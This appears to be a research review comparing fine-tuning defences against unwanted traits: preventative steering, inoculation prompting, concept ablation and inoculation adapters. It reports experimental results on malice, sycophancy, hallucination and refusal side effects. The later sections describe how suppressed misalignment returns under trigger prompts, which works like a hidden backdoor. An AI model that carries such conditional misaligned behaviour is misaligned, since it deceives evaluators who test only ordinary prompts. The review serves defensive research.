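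A model with one hidden number h shows why this can work. Suppose it gives a cruel answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) and h starts at −2, so 12% of its answers are cruel. If 90% of the training responses are cruel, plain SFT raises h to 2.2, where 90% of the model's answers are cruel. If the developer adds a steering vector of 4.2 to h during training, the model already matches the data, so the average gradient is zero and h stays at −2. Without the vector, 12% of its answers are still cruel. If the vector is 6, 98% of the model's answers are cruel at the start of training, which is more than in the data, so training lowers h to −3.8. Without the vector, only 2% of its answers are then cruel.

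Inoculation prompting does something similar with text. Two groups published it in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the added text in the system prompt, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put it in the user's message. In both versions, the developer replaces each training prompt x with a prompt x′ that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tunes on the original responses, and goes back to ordinary prompts afterwards. Inoculation prompting is therefore SFT with a changed prompt. It is also the reverse of context distillation, because the prompt stays in place during training and the weights don't have to reproduce its effect.

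### Which prompts work

In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals. A prompt about capital letters had the opposite effect.

They also used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to reduce emergent misalignment from three datasets. One of these contained only unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and nothing harmful. The prompt had to describe the trait. For a dataset of insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no effect.

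Their explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. It raises p for the tokens that express the trait, which leaves less output error, p − q, for training to correct. In a second experiment that supports this, they taught a model to write in capitals when its name was Alice and in Spanish when its name was Bob. Prompts that relied on this association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.

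Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of unwanted behaviour and found that prompts which evoked the behaviour more strongly before training usually prevented it better. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, they trained a base model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that pass the visible test by hard-coding its answer. None of their prompts made the original model do this, yet after training with two of the four prompts, it wrote more correct programs than before.

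A prompt can make a response more likely without making it common enough to appear in samples, so this case doesn't refute the explanation. But the case also fits another explanation, that the model learns to cheat when asked. The behaviour would then still be in the weights, and a suitable prompt could elicit it.

Small changes in wording can matter too. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

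### Comparing the two at equal cost

Grant and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA on 4,681 malicious responses. A judge model scored the trained model's answers from 0 to 100 for "evil". The strength of steering depends on ε. For prompting, they drew a prompt at random for each training example, and drawing from a larger set gave a weaker defence.

To match the strengths, they rewrote the malicious responses in capital letters. A selective defence should keep out the malice and still let the model learn the capitals. They chose the smallest set of prompts that preserved at least half of the capitals, which was three, and the closest steering strength, which was ε = 2. Their results at other strengths show how much depends on this choice:

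| Training on malicious text in capitals | "Evil" score | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

At equal "evil" scores, the model learned somewhat more of the capitals with steering than with the prompt in every comparison, though the differences were small and came from single runs. At full strength, both methods also blocked almost all learning of style. A near-zero score for an unwanted trait is therefore weak evidence that a method blocks only that trait.

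The selectivity of prompting also depends on ordinary training choices. Grant and colleagues computed the loss on the prompts as well as the responses. In a version of the Spanish experiment with translated answers, the Spanish prompt preserved only 35% of the capitals with this loss, but 92% when they computed the loss on the responses alone.

The table compares the methods at the matched strengths, on malicious text with ordinary capitalisation. The gradient and loss come from the model before training:

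| | Plain SFT | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Effect on a model that already had the trait, relative to plain SFT | | −61.0 | −0.7 |
| Gradient along the trait vector (cosine) | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss per response token | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |
| Shift of activations along the trait vector after training | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

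The two methods prevented the trait about equally well, but only steering removed much of it from a model that already had it. The placebo test with a random vector showed that the vector's content mattered.

The example with one hidden number shows why steering can remove a trait. If h is already 2.2 and the developer adds 4.2, the model overshoots the data, and training lowers h to −2. The final h depends on the vector's size, not on where h started. Grant and colleagues found nearly the same pattern. Steering lowered the existing trait by 8.9 points at a strength of ε = 0.5 and by 88.4 points at ε = 9. Each reduction was within 2.8 points of the amount that steering at the same strength prevented in a fresh model.

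A prompt that asks for malice has little effect on a model that is already malicious, so it leaves little for training to correct. Prompting had a slightly larger effect where the trait was weaker. In a model with a trait score of 34.3, single prompts lowered the score by 4.8 points more than plain SFT did, compared with 28.2 points for steering.

### What the gradient and the loss explain

The gradient measurement asks which way training would move the activations if it could change them directly. At each response token, Grant and colleagues computed

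C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

where h is the residual stream at layer 20 and v is the vector for "evil". A positive value means that gradient descent pushes towards the trait. The averages are tiny, as is usual in a space with thousands of dimensions, but they are meaningful, because the average along a random direction was close to zero.

Plain SFT pushed the model towards the trait. Prompting nearly cancelled this push, and steering reversed it. Prompting also lowered the loss on the malicious text, which fits the explanation that prompting makes the trait less surprising. Steering at ε = 2 raised the loss, so that explanation can't account for all of steering's effect.

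For steering, the loss and the gradient are closely linked. Since the method adds εv at every token, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

As ε grows, the loss falls while training still pushes towards the trait, then rises once training pushes away from it. Grant and colleagues found the lowest loss at ε = 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. Beyond that point, the vector adds more of the trait than is needed to fit the data. The defence still kept improving, as its score fell from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 2.8 at ε = 9.

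To test whether the direction of the push causes the model to learn the trait, they edited the gradients during one epoch of training. At every layer, they forced the component along v to point away from the trait, forced it to point towards the trait, or removed it:

| Defence | Unedited | Forced away | Forced towards | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
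| Prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the push towards the trait made the model malicious even when it trained on normal responses, with a score of 97.7. The same edits along a random direction had no effect on undefended training. So the direction of the push can cause the trait. However, these edits are drastic, and forcing the push towards the trait made the model much less coherent.

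In the last column, removing the component hardly helped plain SFT, so bringing the push to zero isn't enough to keep the trait out. Steering lost part of its protection without the component, and prompting lost none. The reversed gradient therefore explains some of the protection from steering, but very little of the protection from prompting.

The size of the gradient change also did not predict which defence would work better. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the gradient about seven times as much as prompting did, but the "evil" score was 55.8 after steering and 0.9 after prompting. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0 despite a large change in the gradient, while prompting lowered it to 60.7.

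### Removing the trait direction, or training it separately

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes directions for an unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning, whereas preventative steering adds them. The developer identifies the directions beforehand and stops removing them once training ends. The gradient loses the same components, so training can't lower the loss by using those directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

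Drake and Eberstadt's own experiments show that working against the trait can also backfire. They fully fine-tuned models on bad medical advice while steering away from a direction for misalignment. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Random directions caused no increase. The example with one hidden number suggests a reason. If the developer subtracts 2 from h during training, h has to rise to 4.2 to match the data, and the model is cruel 99% of the time once the subtraction stops. Removing a direction altogether doesn't cause this compensation, because any increase in h is removed too.

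They also found that the need for a defence can depend on how the developer does SFT. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, the rate was above 20% with both methods. Most tests of these defences use LoRA, so they may exaggerate the benefit for some datasets.

Riché and colleagues replace the vector or prompt with a small set of weights, which they call an inoculation adapter:

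1. Train a LoRA adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the task data.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

In two variants, the model also learns when to weaken the first adapter. Riché and colleagues compared all three versions with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, CAFT and the KL penalty in their nine setups. On average, the adapters gave the best trade-offs. The basic adapter version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but preserved less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. CAFT had a worse average trade-off than the best methods. The confidence intervals were wide, so the ranking could easily change with other tasks.

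The adapters had a clearer advantage when a prompt couldn't evoke the trait. In one setup, all the training responses were in French written in a letter-shifting cipher, and the goal was to teach the model to answer in French but not to use the cipher. The original model couldn't write in the cipher on request, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning to do so. Models trained with the adapters answered in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French.

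A random adapter with weights of the same overall size did no better than plain SFT, so the adapter's content mattered. But an adapter for an unrelated trait helped somewhat in several setups. The models may have learned to show their new traits only when that adapter was present.

The method also needs extra data. For the setup with reckless advice in French, a model rewrote 5,000 ordinary chat responses to be badly misaligned. A developer who can do that could probably have a model rewrite the task responses to be safe, and then use plain SFT.

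### Side effects on refusals

Preventative steering can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the trait. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on hallucinated or sycophantic responses while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured how often attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

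| Model | Hallucination, strength 0 → 3 | Sycophancy, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector made the models much safer on this test, even though it was poor at preventing hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above in every model. Accuracy on general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only hallucination and general knowledge would have missed the safety gain.

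With the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B improved slightly on a second safety benchmark, but the share of unsafe requests it answered on a third benchmark rose from 42% to 59%.

Much of the improvement with the hallucination vector may come from limiting damage done by the training data. At strength 0, which is plain SFT, the models trained on hallucinated responses were far easier to attack than those trained on sycophantic ones, so the hallucinated responses had probably weakened refusals. The audit can't show whether the improvement depends on the vector's content, because it had no random vector for comparison and each result comes from a single run.

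### Traits that come back

If a model has learned to show a trait only when a prompt asks for it, other prompts might also evoke the trait. Tan and colleagues noticed this in their first experiments, where the prompt "You write secure code" evoked misalignment in a model they had inoculated against it.

In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that included harmless-looking answers matching Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model its name in the answer format used for those biographical questions. Models trained without the inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the prompt almost eliminated this in most runs when the test had no system prompt, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to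 nearly 100%.

Other prompts also worked as triggers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the trained models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. Even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the name appeared at a substantial rate. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the size of the problem depends heavily on how the inoculation prompt is worded.

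Similar wording only partly predicts which prompts will bring back a trait after inoculation. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against misalignment from five datasets. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. Across many other prompts, the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how closely the model's activations resembled those from inoculated training, and 0.67 with how closely the prompt's wording resembled the inoculation prompt's. For the trait of writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. Activation similarity could help developers choose which prompts to test, though these correlations don't show that the activations cause the trait to return.

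Inoculation at an earlier stage of training has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that every prompt containing the special inoculation token raised misalignment, and negating the prompt often failed to prevent this.

Plain SFT can leave hidden triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and four times as much ordinary chat data. The model looked almost perfectly aligned in standard tests, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when instructed in the system prompt to answer in the form of a Python string. Testing only ordinary prompts could therefore unfairly favour either inoculation or data mixing.

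Training on the model's own text reduced the problem in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained the same model on those answers and kept the prompt in place. When they restored the prompt at test time, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Two related prompts no longer brought misalignment back. In a similar experiment, training Qwen3-32B on its own text did not help much. BCT may also fix the problem, since it almost eliminated returning misbehaviour in Gautam and colleagues' experiments.

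Steering also has some of these effects. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models under a short system prompt. When they switched to Qwen's default prompt for testing, the "evil" score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 for models trained with steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 for those trained with inoculation prompting, but by only 6.7 points after plain SFT. Much of the malice that remained after either defence therefore depended on the training context.

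Inoculation adapters left fewer triggers than prompts did. Riché and colleagues tested for triggers with system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. In three setups where inoculation prompting left strong triggers, they found no new ones with the basic adapter. One variant of the adapter had several, though they were weaker than those from prompting. Adapters probably leave fewer triggers because no system prompt can fully recreate the discarded weights, whereas a new prompt can easily resemble the inoculation prompt.

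### Would SFT on the defended model's outputs do as well?

No published experiment appears to have compared preventative steering or inoculation prompting with an output-matched control, which would fine-tune a model on answers sampled from the treated model after the vector or prompt is removed. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on its own text, but this was not such a control because the answers were deliberately false and the model produced them before any defence was applied.

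A copy of the original model trained on the defended model's answers would probably do about as well as the defended model in ordinary tests. A successfully defended model answers questions about extreme sports in French and gives sensible advice, so its answers resemble the clean dataset a developer would have written. Riché and colleagues treat SFT on such a dataset as the ideal result. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings. SFT on this data led to lower accuracy than SFT on data without the misleading pattern, and the best inoculation prompt made up most of the difference. Inoculation prompting is useful because it needs no clean responses, but these results give little reason to expect it to generalise better than SFT on clean ones.

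The copy might even be safer. If researchers filtered out any remaining bad answers, it would never train on the unwanted trait, so a prompt resembling the inoculation prompt would have little of the trait to elicit. The copy might also inherit some of the defended model's internal changes. Blank and colleagues found that students trained by SFT on a steered model's text acquire its steering direction, but their teachers were still being steered when they generated the text. After preventative steering, the vector has been removed and the model's activations have shifted away from the trait. Whether SFT would pass on that shift is an open question.

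Further training could also distinguish the steered model from a copy trained only on its answers. Grant and colleagues found that the gradient towards the trait, measured without the vector, grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308 over the course of preventative steering. If a developer later trained the steered model on similar data with no defence, the initial push towards the trait would be stronger than it was in the original model, and the trait might appear sooner. The copy may not have this weakness. Training both models on the same malicious data would show whether it does.
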